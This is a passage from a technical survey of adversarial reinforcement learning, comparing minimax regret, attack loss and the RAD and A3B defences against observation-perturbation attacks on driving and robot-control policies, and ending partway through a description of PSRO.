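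The two rules go back to decision theory, where Wald proposed max-min and Savage proposed minimax regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with an adversary that builds mazes for the defender to solve. An adversary that minimises the defender's return can block the way to the goal, so that every policy fails and the defender learns nothing. The regret in such a maze is zero because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret builds mazes that are hard but solvable.

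Dennis and colleagues also prove a result about tasks where the gap between success and failure returns is larger than the variation within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret chooses a policy that does so as well. Max-min lacks this property, because a single case where success is impossible can determine every policy's worst return.

One weakness of minimax regret is that it depends only on the largest shortfall, so a policy R that earns 9, 9 and 2 ties with P, although P is never worse and sometimes better. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds that this can stall training, because the adversary keeps choosing cases in which the defender cannot improve.

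Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also reverse the ranking. A specialist S that earns 0, 0 and 9 raises the benchmark against the strong attacker from 3 to 9. The worst shortfall is then 7 for P, 6 for Q and 10 for S. A defender that does not randomise now prefers Q to P, although the returns of P and Q have not changed.

The term "exploitability" also has two meanings. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) uses it for the shortfall from the best response, while Liu, Deng and colleagues use it for the shortfall from the max-min value. Minimising the latter produces the max-min policy.

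### Attack loss

In their work on regret-based adversarial defence (RAD), Belaire and colleagues define regret without any alternative policy. Writing $\varnothing$ for an adversary that leaves the observations unchanged, attack loss is

$$L(\mu,\nu)=J(\mu,\varnothing)-J(\mu,\nu)$$

In adversarial reinforcement learning, "minimax regret policy" can mean the policy whose largest attack loss over all adversaries is smallest, where attack loss is the return a policy loses when it is attacked. Savage's minimax regret rule in decision theory instead measures how far a policy's return falls short of the best return any policy could get against the same adversary. If an attack can reduce policy P's return by 8 and policy Q's by only 2, attack loss picks Q, but Savage's rule can still pick P if P's return is enough higher than Q's.

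Attack loss agrees with max-min in this case, but the two can disagree. A policy C might ignore its observations, for example by keeping a car in the slow lane at a constant speed whatever its sensors report. Its attack loss is zero because altering the observations cannot change its actions. No policy can have a smaller maximum loss, because an adversary that changes nothing always causes zero loss. If C earns 1 in every column of the first table, it ranks above both P and Q by attack loss but last by max-min and minimax regret.

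C's loss is exactly zero only if the attack leaves the first observation unchanged, because Belaire and colleagues compare the two values at the same observed state. Otherwise the two values belong to different true starting states, and the formula also counts the difference between those states. The measure is still flawed, since C acts the same way with and without the attack.

Ignoring observations is sometimes the right choice, as in the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, where acting at random helped under attack. Attack loss cannot distinguish this case from a car that always drives badly, because it does not measure how good the policy was without an attack.

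In later work, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, pair a version of attack loss with the ordinary goal of a high return. They call this version Adversarial Counterfactual Error and compute the attacked value from the defender's beliefs about the true state. During training they subtract an estimate of the loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the usual measure of how good an action is. If the estimate were exact, this would amount to maximising

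$$J(\mu,\varnothing)-\lambda L(\mu,\nu)=(1-\lambda)\,J(\mu,\varnothing)+\lambda\,J(\mu,\nu)$$

For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the returns with and without the attack. At $\lambda=1$ only the attacked return counts, as in max-min. Above 1, the objective penalises the defender for doing well when nobody attacks. With the strong attacker in the example, the best policy is P for $\lambda$ below 5/6, Q between 5/6 and 2, and C above 2, so $\lambda$ determines whether the policy that ignores its observations is best.

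### What changes when the adversary is bounded

A bounded-rationality model replaces the set of all adversaries with a few levels. This affects each of the four quantities differently.

Restricting the adversary to a bounded-rationality model makes the benchmarks for minimax regret available. Without that restriction, the defender would need a best response to each of infinitely many adversaries. Dennis and colleagues approximate the benchmark by training a second agent alongside the defender. In a level-$k$ hierarchy, the best response to the level-$k$ adversary is the level-$(k+1)$ defender, which training has already produced.

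But minimax regret can also undo the advantage of assuming a bounded adversary. In the two-target game, guarding A is the best response to both the level-0 and the level-1 adversary, so if these are the only possibilities, always guarding A has no regret. If the level-2 adversary, which strikes B, is also possible, the defender minimizes its worst-case regret, at 0.8, by guarding A with probability 0.8. This is the same minimax policy it would use without assuming that the adversary is bounded.

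The cognitive hierarchy avoids this by giving the levels fixed weights $w(k)$. The average regret is then

$$\sum_k w(k)\max_{\mu'}J(\mu',\nu_k)\;-\;\sum_k w(k)\,J(\mu,\nu_k)$$

The first sum does not depend on the defender's policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. The choice between the two matters only if the weights are uncertain. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the weights can take any values, the worst average regret equals the worst regret against a single opponent, which leads again to the minimax policy in the two-target game.

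Aggarwal and How propose a middle course. They study a capture-the-flag game in which one team does not know where the other has put its flag, but the same method would work for unknown levels. The defender starts with estimated probabilities and a threshold $\delta$. Any group of possibilities with a total estimated probability of at most $\delta$ must also have a total true probability of at most $\delta$. The true probabilities are otherwise unrestricted. With estimates of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12% and a threshold of 12%, the true distribution could put everything on the third possibility, but neither of the last two could exceed 12%.

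In the two-target game, suppose the defender assumes that at most 10% of adversaries are at level 2. Always guarding A then has a worst-case average regret of 0.1, against 0.8 for the minimax policy. Aggarwal and How prove that their solution gives the best lower bound on return relative to a defender who knew the true possibility. This bound holds only if the real distribution satisfies the constraint. They also stress that a better bound on regret does not imply a higher return, even in the worst case.

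For external regret, the adversaries are whoever turned up, so a bounded model matters only if it restricts the policies that the defender is compared with. A defender that picks from a library $\tilde\Pi$ of trained responses can have low regret relative to the library and still do badly if the library contains nothing suitable. Liu, Deng and colleagues measure the difference as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\tilde\Pi,\Pi)=\max_{\nu}\Bigl(\max_{\mu\in\Pi}J(\mu,\nu)-\max_{\mu\in\tilde\Pi}J(\mu,\nu)\Bigr)$$

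The average external regret relative to all policies is at most the average regret relative to the library plus this gap. A library of exact level-k responses has no gap for the levels it covers. It may have one for a mixture of levels, because the best response to a mixture can lie outside the library, and the gap could be large for an adversary of another kind.

The benchmark for policy regret depends on the attacker's assumed reaction rule. A defender that always uses Q has no policy regret against the attacker that punishes P. Against an oblivious attacker that always sends the weak attack, the same defender has the same returns but a policy regret of 5 per episode, because P would not have been punished.

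Attack loss is always measured against the policy's own unattacked return, so changing the set of adversaries affects only the maximum taken over that set. With the strong attacker removed, P, Q and C all have an attack loss of zero, although P's return is ten times C's. Minimising attack loss may not produce a best response even when the adversary is known exactly. Against the strong attacker, C has the smallest loss, but its return is 1 and Q's is 3. RAD-CHT combines a cognitive hierarchy with CCER (Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret), a step-by-step approximation of attack loss. It therefore differs from the standard hierarchy both in what its defender optimises and in how it models the adversary.

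## A regret-minimising defence built on a cognitive hierarchy

Regret-based adversarial defence (RAD) is a family of three training methods that Belaire and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. The adversary in their setting alters the defender's observations within a small radius of the true state. RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO do not model this adversary, while RAD-CHT trains the defender against a cognitive hierarchy of attackers. All three minimise CCER as a proxy for attack loss, which is too hard to minimise directly.

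### From attack loss to CCER

Belaire and colleagues want the policy that minimises the largest attack loss over all adversaries, and they give three reasons why standard methods cannot find it. There can be infinitely many adversaries to check. A policy gradient would require simulating a combinatorial number of altered trajectories. Attack loss also lacks optimal substructure, the property that the best policy from now on includes the best policy from the next step on. Q-learning relies on this property to compute a state's value from the best value one step later.

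Subtracting the value under attack from the value without it shows where the property fails. Suppose the defender observes $z$ and takes action $a$, while the true state is $s$. Let $z'$ be the next observation if $z$ had been the true state and nobody had interfered, and $z'_\nu$ the next observation that the adversary actually shows. The loss from $z$ onwards is then

$$L(z) = r(z,a)-r(s,a) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[L(z'_\nu)\bigr] \;+\; \gamma\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[V^\mu(z')\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[V^\mu(z'_\nu)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

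The formula adds the reward lost at this step, the future loss, and a correction for the attack moving the defender to a different state from the one it would otherwise have reached. The correction depends on how much reward the later policy earns from each of these two states, not on how much it loses to attacks. A policy that minimises attack loss from the next step on can therefore make the total larger.

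CCER drops the correction. It also draws the next observation as if $z$ were true, and it replaces the reward in the true state with the lowest reward in any state that the adversary could have disguised as $z$:

$$\mathrm{CCER}^\mu(z) = r(z,a) - \min_{s\in B(z)} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim P(\cdot|z,a)}\bigl[\mathrm{CCER}^\mu(z')\bigr]$$

This is an ordinary MDP with a cost in place of a reward. The cost of action $a$ at observation $z$ is the gap between the first two terms, which is never negative because $B(z)$ contains $z$. The problem has optimal substructure because the defender's later choices affect only the last term and do not change which observation comes next, so replacing them with the choices that minimise CCER cannot raise the total. If the values were stored in a small table, the convergence proof for Q-learning would apply again.

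The simplification reduces accuracy because CCER counts only differences in immediate reward. If an altered observation leads a car into a gap that is about to close, the wrong move may not lower the reward at first. CCER still counts the crash a step later if the true trajectory has stayed within the permitted radius of the observed one. It misses the damage when small errors grow quickly, as they do when a walking robot loses its balance. CCER can also exceed the true loss, because a state with a low reward now may lead to high rewards later, in which case a sensible adversary would not alter the observation.

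Sparse rewards cause trouble for the same reason. In the video game Pong, most moves earn nothing, so most costs are zero and give the learner little information. Under the same gradient-based attack, RAD-DRN scored 14 out of a possible 21 in Pong, while two older defences scored 20 and 21.

### Defenders without a model of the adversary

RAD-DRN is a deep Q-network that learns CCER instead of return and picks the action with the lowest estimate. Belaire and colleagues look for the lowest reward near an observation by sampling ten neighbouring states, which they found sufficient after trying 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method requires the reward an action would have received in states the defender is not in, which is easy to get in a simulator but not on a real road. In RAD-PPO, an additional network estimates the lowest reward.

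CCER does not measure how much reward a policy collects, so a robot that stands still might minimise it. RAD-DRN therefore adds a final stage of 500 episodes without an adversary, in which another network learns to choose between the action with the highest ordinary value and the action with the lowest CCER. This network maximises the ordinary value minus CCER times a caution weight, so it should take risks only where neighbouring states offer similar rewards.

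RAD-PPO adjusts the policy directly. Belaire and colleagues prove that the gradient has the usual form,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CCER}(z_0) = \mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{CCER}(z,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(a|z)\bigr]$$

This is to be expected once CCER is the cost in an ordinary MDP. The PPO update uses an advantage with the sign reversed, so an action counts as good if its CCER is below the policy's average. The published gradient has no term for ordinary return, but a later paper by the same authors gives RAD the same robustness weight as other defences, 0.2, which suggests that the implementation added CCER to the normal PPO objective.

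### RAD-CHT level by level

At level 0, the defender and the attacker both act completely at random. From level 1 up, each side trains against the other's lower levels, but the two sides have different objectives.

The level-$k$ defender minimises a version of CCER in which a weighted average over attackers replaces the worst neighbouring state. With $s^{(h)}$ the true state that the level-$h$ attacker would have shown as $z$, its cost at each step is

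$$r(z,a) - \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} w_k(h)\, r(s^{(h)},a), \qquad w_k(h) \propto \frac{(k-1)^h}{h!}$$

The level-$k$ attacker minimises the defender's ordinary return, averaged over the lower-level defenders with the same weights. Training it is a standard single-agent problem. The attacker draws a defender level at the start of each episode, plays against that defender, and shifts its policy towards alterations that left the defender with less reward.

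The weights are those of a Poisson distribution, cut off at level $k-1$ and rescaled. But the mean is $k-1$, so it rises with the level, whereas Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated a single mean for the whole population and kept it the same for every player. The table compares the weights with those for their default mean of 1.5:

| Player's level | RAD-CHT weights on levels 0, 1, 2, … | Weights with a fixed mean of 1.5 |
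|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.41, 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.24, 0.36, 0.27, 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.03, 0.12, 0.23, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.26, 0.13, 0.05 |

With a fixed mean, the weights on opponent levels converge as the defender's level rises. In RAD-CHT, the two highest opponent levels always have equal weight, and simple opponents get less and less weight as the defender's level rises. A level-5 defender puts 62% of its weight on attackers at levels 3 and 4, compared with 18% under the fixed mean. This greater weight on the highest levels brings RAD-CHT closer to the level-k model.

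The change affects the defender's choice in the two-target game. With a fixed mean of 2, the defender guards the valuable target A at every level. With RAD-CHT's weights, and both sides playing for ordinary losses, it guards A at levels 1 to 5 but switches to B at level 6, where it assigns a probability of just under 20% to a strike at A. It then risks the loss of 4 that it avoided with the fixed mean.

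Random play at level 0 creates a different problem when the attacker can only alter observations. If "completely at random" means that the level-0 defender ignores its observations, no attack can change its behaviour, and the level-1 attacker has nothing to learn. The level-2 attacker is then the first that can learn a useful attack, because it can influence the level-1 defender. A defender must therefore be at least at level 3 to train against a purposeful attack, and even at level 3 that attack has a weight of only 0.4.

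Because the objectives differ, the level-k defender's guarantee of at least the minimax value does not carry over to a defender that minimises CCER. The attacker also has an incentive to look for damage that CCER leaves out, such as an alteration that leaves reward unchanged now but lowers it later.

The two sides also treat uncertainty about the opponent differently. The attacker meets one defender level for a whole episode, while the defender averages over all attacker levels at every step. The defender therefore cannot work out during an episode which attacker it is facing.

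Computing the defender's cost also requires inferring the true state from each observation. To allow this, Belaire and colleagues assume that an attacker's policy is deterministic and never maps two true states to the same observation. A random level-0 attacker breaks this assumption, and a trained attacker may well break it, for example by showing an empty lane whenever a car is near.

### Scores on driving and robot tasks

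Belaire and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated driving tasks, three robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and four Atari games. They compared the methods with three earlier defences. CARRL picks the action with the best worst-case value, RADIAL adds a penalty for vulnerability to the training objective, and WocaR steers the policy towards actions with good worst-case results.

In the driving tasks, the defender sees the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and earns points for time in the fast lane without a collision. The main attacker is a Q-learner that trains against the finished defender. It shifts the apparent position of a nearby vehicle within a radius about 20% larger than the one the defender trained for. Each result averages 50 random seeds with ten episodes each. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, then the score against this attacker.

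| Method | Straight highway | Merging | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.6 / 2.4 | 14.9 / 11.3 | 10.3 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 2.4 |
| WocaR | 21.5 / 6.2 | 14.9 / 12.0 | 6.8 / 6.1 | 10.0 / 9.5 |
| CARRL | 24.4 / 4.9 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 9.8 / 9.8 | 8.0 / 7.5 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 / 22.7 | 14.9 / 13.2 | 10.4 / 9.3 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 / 20.6 | 13.9 / 13.9 | 9.2 / 9.0 | 9.9 / 9.7 |
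| RAD-CHT | 21.8 / 21.1 | 14.7 / 14.7 | 9.8 / 9.1 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

The gains are largest on the straight highway (highway-fast-v0). RAD-CHT lost less than a point to the learned attacker, while RADIAL, which scored highest without an attack, lost more than 26. RAD-CHT also held up best against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the defender's own gradients to find a harmful alteration. It scored 21.5, compared with 20.0 for RAD-PPO and 6.2 for WocaR.

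The other columns are less favourable. CARRL had the highest score against the learned attacker on the roundabout, although Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat all other robust approaches in every driving environment. At the intersection, RAD-CHT scored less than half as much as the other two RAD methods. It lost almost nothing to the attack, but only because it drove badly with or without one, which attack loss does not measure.

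The attackers may also have been weaker than they could have been. The learned attacker trained for only 10,000 frames, which Belaire and colleagues consider enough for a simple problem. It could alter only every second observation in the driving tests and every fifth in the Atari tests. They set this limit to avoid critical failures, which they considered unhelpful for comparing the methods, although a defence is meant to prevent such failures.

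A smaller test on the straight highway shows how the RAD policies resist attack. The test used an attack that alters observations only at selected times.

| Method | Attacks that changed the defender's action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 |

All the methods score about 22 here without an attack. RADIAL almost always kept its action under attack, but the few attacks that changed it cut its score drastically. RAD-CHT changed its action in most attacks but lost only about two points, presumably because it stayed in situations where a wrong move did little harm.

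On the robot tasks, the attacks were PGD and the maximal action difference attack (MAD), which looks for the observation that changes the policy's action the most. The table gives the mean score and its reported spread:

| Task and attack | PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 2741 ± 104 | 3737 ± 75 | 3136 ± 463 | 3473 ± 23 | 3506 ± 377 |
| Hopper, MAD | 970 ± 19 | 2401 ± 13 | 1510 ± 519 | 2783 ± 325 | 2910 ± 699 |
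| Hopper, PGD | 36 ± 156 | 3070 ± 31 | 2647 ± 310 | 3110 ± 30 | 3055 ± 152 |
| HalfCheetah, no attack | 5566 ± 12 | 4724 ± 76 | 3993 ± 152 | 4426 ± 54 | 4230 ± 140 |
| HalfCheetah, MAD | 1483 ± 20 | 4008 ± 450 | 3530 ± 458 | 4240 ± 4 | 4180 ± 37 |
| HalfCheetah, PGD | −27 ± 1308 | 3911 ± 129 | 3475 ± 610 | 4022 ± 851 | 3934 ± 486 |
| Walker2d, no attack | 3635 ± 12 | 5251 ± 10 | 4594 ± 974 | 4743 ± 78 | 4790 ± 61 |
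| Walker2d, MAD | 680 ± 1570 | 3895 ± 128 | 3928 ± 1305 | 3922 ± 426 | 4228 ± 539 |
| Walker2d, PGD | 730 ± 262 | 3480 ± 3 | 3944 ± 508 | 4136 ± 639 | 4009 ± 516 |

One of the two RAD methods has the best average score in all six rows with an attack, but often by less than the spread. Under MAD on Walker2d, for example, RAD-PPO, WocaR and RADIAL are within 33 points of each other. All the defences are far better than plain PPO, and RADIAL scores highest among the defences on all three tasks without an attack.

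### What the hierarchy adds

The natural comparison for RAD-CHT is RAD-PPO, which minimises CCER without modelling any attacker. On the robot tasks, RAD-PPO did better in four of the six tests with an attack, but in five of those six tests the difference was smaller than the larger of the two spreads. RAD-CHT was slightly ahead on three driving tasks and far behind at the intersection. Belaire and colleagues conclude that RAD-PPO performed best on average over all their experiments.

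The Atari experiments omit RAD-CHT because the available hardware could not hold the models for all levels in memory at once. Memory use grows with each level, and Atari policies are already larger because they process images.

The paper does not state how many levels RAD-CHT used, and neither its main text nor its appendix reports a test that varies the number. If the defender stopped at level 2, it may never have trained against an attacker that had anything to exploit. In that case, its good results would come from CCER and from training against more or less random alterations. Scores for the same method at levels 1, 2 and 3 would settle this. Training a defender for ordinary return against the same attackers would also separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the objective.

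A test against attackers outside the hierarchy is also missing. Belaire and colleagues show that PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains a defender against a strong learned attacker, performs poorly under random alterations. On Hopper its score fell from 3449 to 1564, while RAD-PPO's fell only from 3473 to 3415. They take this as evidence that a defender trained against specific attackers is robust only to those attackers. RAD-CHT also trains against specific attackers, though these include random ones, and they left it out of this comparison.

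### Adversarial Counterfactual Error

In their 2024 successor paper, Belaire and colleagues kept the idea of measuring loss step by step but dropped the hierarchy and the worst neighbouring state. Against a fixed adversary that alters observations, the defender is in a partially observable decision process, so it should act on a belief, which is a probability for each state that might be the true one. They argue that earlier defences perform poorly because they either require the same action for all similar observations or prepare for the worst of them, without accounting for which true states are likely.

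Adversarial Counterfactual Error (ACoE) is the value the defender would have if its observation $z$ were true, minus its value given the belief $b$. Like attack loss, it has no convenient recursion, so they minimise a cumulative version:

$$\delta(z,b) = r(z,a) - \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[\delta(z',b')\bigr]$$

This has the same form as CCER but averages over likely states instead of taking the worst one. Belaire and colleagues also bound the approximation error, which they had not done for CCER. The error is at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$ is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next observation with and without an attack. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

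At a discount of 0.99, the bound is $99K\Xi$. Since rewards here are never negative, ACoE cannot exceed $K$, so the bound is informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 1%. In a deterministic environment, an attack that shifts every observation slightly makes $\Xi$ equal to 1. A second bound depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so it stays small when neighbouring states have similar values and similar successors. They do not when a small change in state determines whether an agent walks or falls.

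Exact beliefs need a model of the environment, so the defender uses one of two shortcuts based only on the current observation. A2B gives more weight to a candidate state the more differently the policy would act there. A3B also asks whether the attacker would have chosen this observation. For each candidate state $s$ it runs a strong gradient attack to find the most disruptive observation $\nu(s)$, and computes the score

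$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{D(\mu(z)\,\|\,\mu(s))}{D(\mu(\nu(s))\,\|\,\mu(s))}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two action distributions differ. A score near 1 means $z$ is about as disruptive as the best attack from $s$, so $s$ is a plausible true state. A score near 0 means the attacker had much better options. The belief is proportional to the exponential of the score.

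A3B in effect models an attacker that prefers stronger attacks but does not always choose the strongest, and it includes no further levels of reasoning. The preference is mild. If the search finds the strongest attack, scores lie between 0 and 1, so no candidate can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. With the ten sampled states that Belaire and colleagues use, the most plausible state has a weight of at most 23%, against 10% if all ten were equally likely. The observation itself would score 0, so the belief gives the least weight to the possibility that nobody has interfered. Training also maximises the ordinary return, which has to make up for this.

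A3B scored higher than RAD on all the robot tasks under both MAD and PGD. On HalfCheetah, it scored 4986 under MAD and 5110 under PGD, while RAD scored 4240 and 4022. On the straight highway, A3B scored 23.2 under MAD and RAD scored 20.6. The RAD figures match those of RAD-PPO on the robot and driving tasks and those of RAD-DRN on Atari, so the comparison does not include RAD-CHT.

A harder test used PA-AD, a learned attacker that plans over many steps. The table also includes the Protected method of Liu, Deng and colleagues, which trains a library of policies and reweights them between episodes based on how well they perform against the attacker.

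| Defender under PA-AD | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 4233 ± 13 | 3864 ± 67 | 2403 ± 129 | 2756 ± 81 |
| A3B | 4478 ± 67 | 4931 ± 166 | 2580 ± 92 | 3205 ± 275 |
| Protected, no adaptation | 2331 ± 277 | 4480 ± 492 | 2210 ± 385 | 3103 ± 96 |
| Protected, 10 episodes | 4522 ± 450 | 5520 ± 31 | 3221 ± 222 | 4186 ± 8 |
| Protected, full adaptation | 4411 ± 718 | 5803 ± 857 | 2896 ± 723 | 4312 ± 281 |

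A3B beat every defender that could not adapt, but Protected overtook it within ten episodes on all four tasks (only narrowly on HalfCheetah). Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot safely go through ten bad episodes while it learns about its attacker. That is a good reason not to use Protected in a car, but a weaker reason to avoid it in a system that can tolerate a few failures, such as a spam filter.

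They also make limited use of partial observability, because the beliefs depend only on the current observation. Adding a memory of two observations brought little improvement and made training much more computationally demanding. Protected, by contrast, depended heavily on its memory. Without it, the HalfCheetah score under MAD fell from 4792 to 2241.

The comparison with older methods is flawed because most of the driving and Atari scores for RADIAL, WocaR, CARRL and RAD are identical to those in the first paper, although the reported attacks have changed. Scores listed under the learned attacker in the first paper are listed under MAD in its successor, and the PGD radius is 0.1 instead of 3/255 or 5/255. If the older scores come from weaker attacks, A3B's advantage is larger than the reported one, but if only the labels are wrong, the reported advantage is correct. The group that designed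 RAD and A3B produced all these results. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library for attacks and defences, reports that no universally effective defence has yet emerged.

Belaire and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the weight that training gives to the estimated error. On HalfCheetah, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the score without an attack from 5538 to 4286, as expected, but it also lowered the score under MAD from 4986 to 4021. If the estimate equalled the true loss to that attack and training found the best policy, a higher weight could not reduce the attacked return. So the estimate must differ from the true loss, or training must have fallen short of the best policy.

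Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, learn this weight. They maximise return subject to a minimum worst-case return, raising the weight whenever the policy misses the minimum and lowering it when the policy meets it. For each of RADIAL, WocaR and the method of Zhang and colleagues, they bound the largest attack loss by the method's own training term plus a penalty on how much an attack changes the policy's action probabilities.

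The penalty limits how far an attack can divert the defender, which is the part of attack loss that CCER leaves out. However, such bounds favour policies whose actions hardly change under attack. They would be largely uninformative about RAD-CHT on the straight highway, where 60% of the attacks changed its action but it still kept most of its score.

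## When training up the levels converges

"Convergence" can mean three things for a defender built from a hierarchy. A training run may settle on the best response to a fixed adversary. The policies may stop changing as the levels rise. Or, as a defender plays more rounds, the average gap per round between it and the best policy in hindsight may shrink. A method can have one of these properties without the others.

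### One level against a fixed opponent

Gallego and colleagues prove that their learning rule for threatened Markov decision processes converges. With $p(o|s)$ again the defender's forecast of the adversary's moves, the proof uses an operator $\mathcal H$ that turns any table $q$ into a new one:

$$(\mathcal H q)(s,a,o)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,o)\Bigl[r(s,a,o)+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_{o'}p(o'|s')\,q(s',a',o')\Bigr]$$

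The correct values are the table that $\mathcal H$ leaves unchanged. To see that learning leads there, take two tables that differ by at most $D$ in any entry and apply $\mathcal H$ to both:

1. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel.
2. The averages over the adversary's next action differ by at most $D$, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap.
3. The maxima over the defender's next action therefore also differ by at most $D$.
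4. Averaging over next states keeps the gap within $D$, and the discount shrinks it to $\gamma D$.

An operator that brings any two tables closer together in this way is a contraction. It leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying it repeatedly approaches that table from any starting point. At a discount of 0.8, which Gallego and colleagues used in the friend-or-foe game, 21 applications cut the error below 1% of its initial value, while a discount of 0.99 requires 459.

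The defender does not know $P$, so it applies the operator one sampled entry at a time. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning covers this if every entry keeps getting updated and the learning rates shrink suitably. But the defender cannot choose the adversary's actions, and if the adversary never takes some action, the entries for that action keep their initial values. This is harmless only because the correct forecast gives those entries no weight.

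The proof assumes that $p$ is the adversary's true policy and never changes. If the forecast is fixed but wrong, learning still converges, because averaging with the wrong probabilities cannot widen a gap either. However, it converges to the wrong table. If the forecast misplaces at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability in each state, the same steps show that the limit is off by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the spread of values in the table. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and a discount of 0.8, this bound is a fifth of the spread. At a discount of 0.99, it is almost five times the spread and is useless to the defender.

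A learning adversary changes $p$ between updates, so each update moves toward a different table. A defender that learns all its levels at once faces the same problem even with the opponents it imagines. The level-2 defender of Gallego and colleagues models an adversary that counts the defender's moves, and those moves change as the defender learns. Training one level at a time avoids this by freezing each opponent.

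Errors can still grow from one level to the next. Best responses are discontinuous, so when two actions have nearly equal values, a small error in those values at one level can change which action is selected, and the next level then trains against a different opponent.

### Whether the policies settle as the levels rise

In a finite game with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the level-$k$ pair of policies depends only on the pair at level $k-1$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the sequence must eventually repeat. If it settles on one pair, each policy is a best response to the other and the pair is an equilibrium. If the game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, as in the two-target game, the sequence cycles through several pairs.

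Level-k reasoning may not reach a pure equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 2 points, and a fourth option beats each of the others by 1 point and draws with itself. Both players choosing the fourth option is an equilibrium. If level 0 plays all four options at random, level 1 picks the fourth and every later level does the same. If level 0 plays rock, the later levels cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever, because the winning reply to each of these earns 2 points and the fourth option earns only 1.

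Spreading belief over several lower levels changes the outcome, and how much depends on the weight each player gives to the newest level below it:

| Weights on the lower levels | Level-5 player | Level-11 player | Level-101 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the newest (level-k) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAD-CHT | 31% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Equal on all levels | 20% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Poisson with a fixed mean of 1.5 | 4.8% | 0.0004% | practically 0 |

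With a fixed mean, the beliefs stop moving almost at once. The policies then settle too, except where two of them are tied in the limit. A designer can even check when to stop. Suppose the level-$k$ policy beats every alternative by a margin $m$ in expected return, and no two policies differ by more than $R$ against any one adversary level. Then no higher level will choose differently as long as

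$$m \;>\; R\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{level}\ge k)}{\Pr(\text{level}<k)}$$

For a level-5 defender, the fraction is 1.9% when the mean is 1.5, so a modest margin is enough. When the mean is 3, the fraction is 23%, and the designer will usually have to train more levels.

This hierarchy converges to a policy that is a best response to the whole assumed population, including its random players. That policy is generally not an equilibrium, which is intentional when the defender wants to exploit limited opponents.

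Under the other three schemes, the weight a player puts on any particular level shrinks to zero as the player's own level rises (in the level-k model, each player puts all the weight on one level). If the policies settled, the players' beliefs would concentrate on those policies, and each side would be best-responding to the other. The policies can therefore settle only at an equilibrium, and they never settle in a game that requires randomising.

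### Averages that converge

With equal weights on all lower levels, the hierarchy becomes fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951. Each player best-responds to the average of everything the other has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in a zero-sum matrix game the players' averages approach minimax play. The individual best responses keep switching, however, so the highest level alone may be as exploitable as any other. A defender that uses this result should therefore draw one of its levels at random and play that policy.

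The averages can converge slowly. In the two-target game, the minimax policy guards A 80% of the time. When both sides start from the same random level 0, the average of the defender's policies below level 13 guards A 96% of the time. This falls to 91% for the average below level 48 and 88% for the average below level 113. An adversary that knows this last average can make the defender lose 0.88 per round, compared with 0.80 for the minimax policy.

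Robinson's theorem also applies to a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, because the game can be written as a huge matrix with one row for each complete policy. The theorem requires both players to follow the procedure and compute exact best responses. It does not apply to the work of Gallego and colleagues, where only the defender counts its opponent's moves.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put these schemes into one algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each side starts with a single random policy, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

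1. Simulate every defender policy against every adversary policy and record the average returns in a matrix.
2. Use the matrix to choose a mixture over each side's policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, with any reinforcement learning method, and add it to the set.

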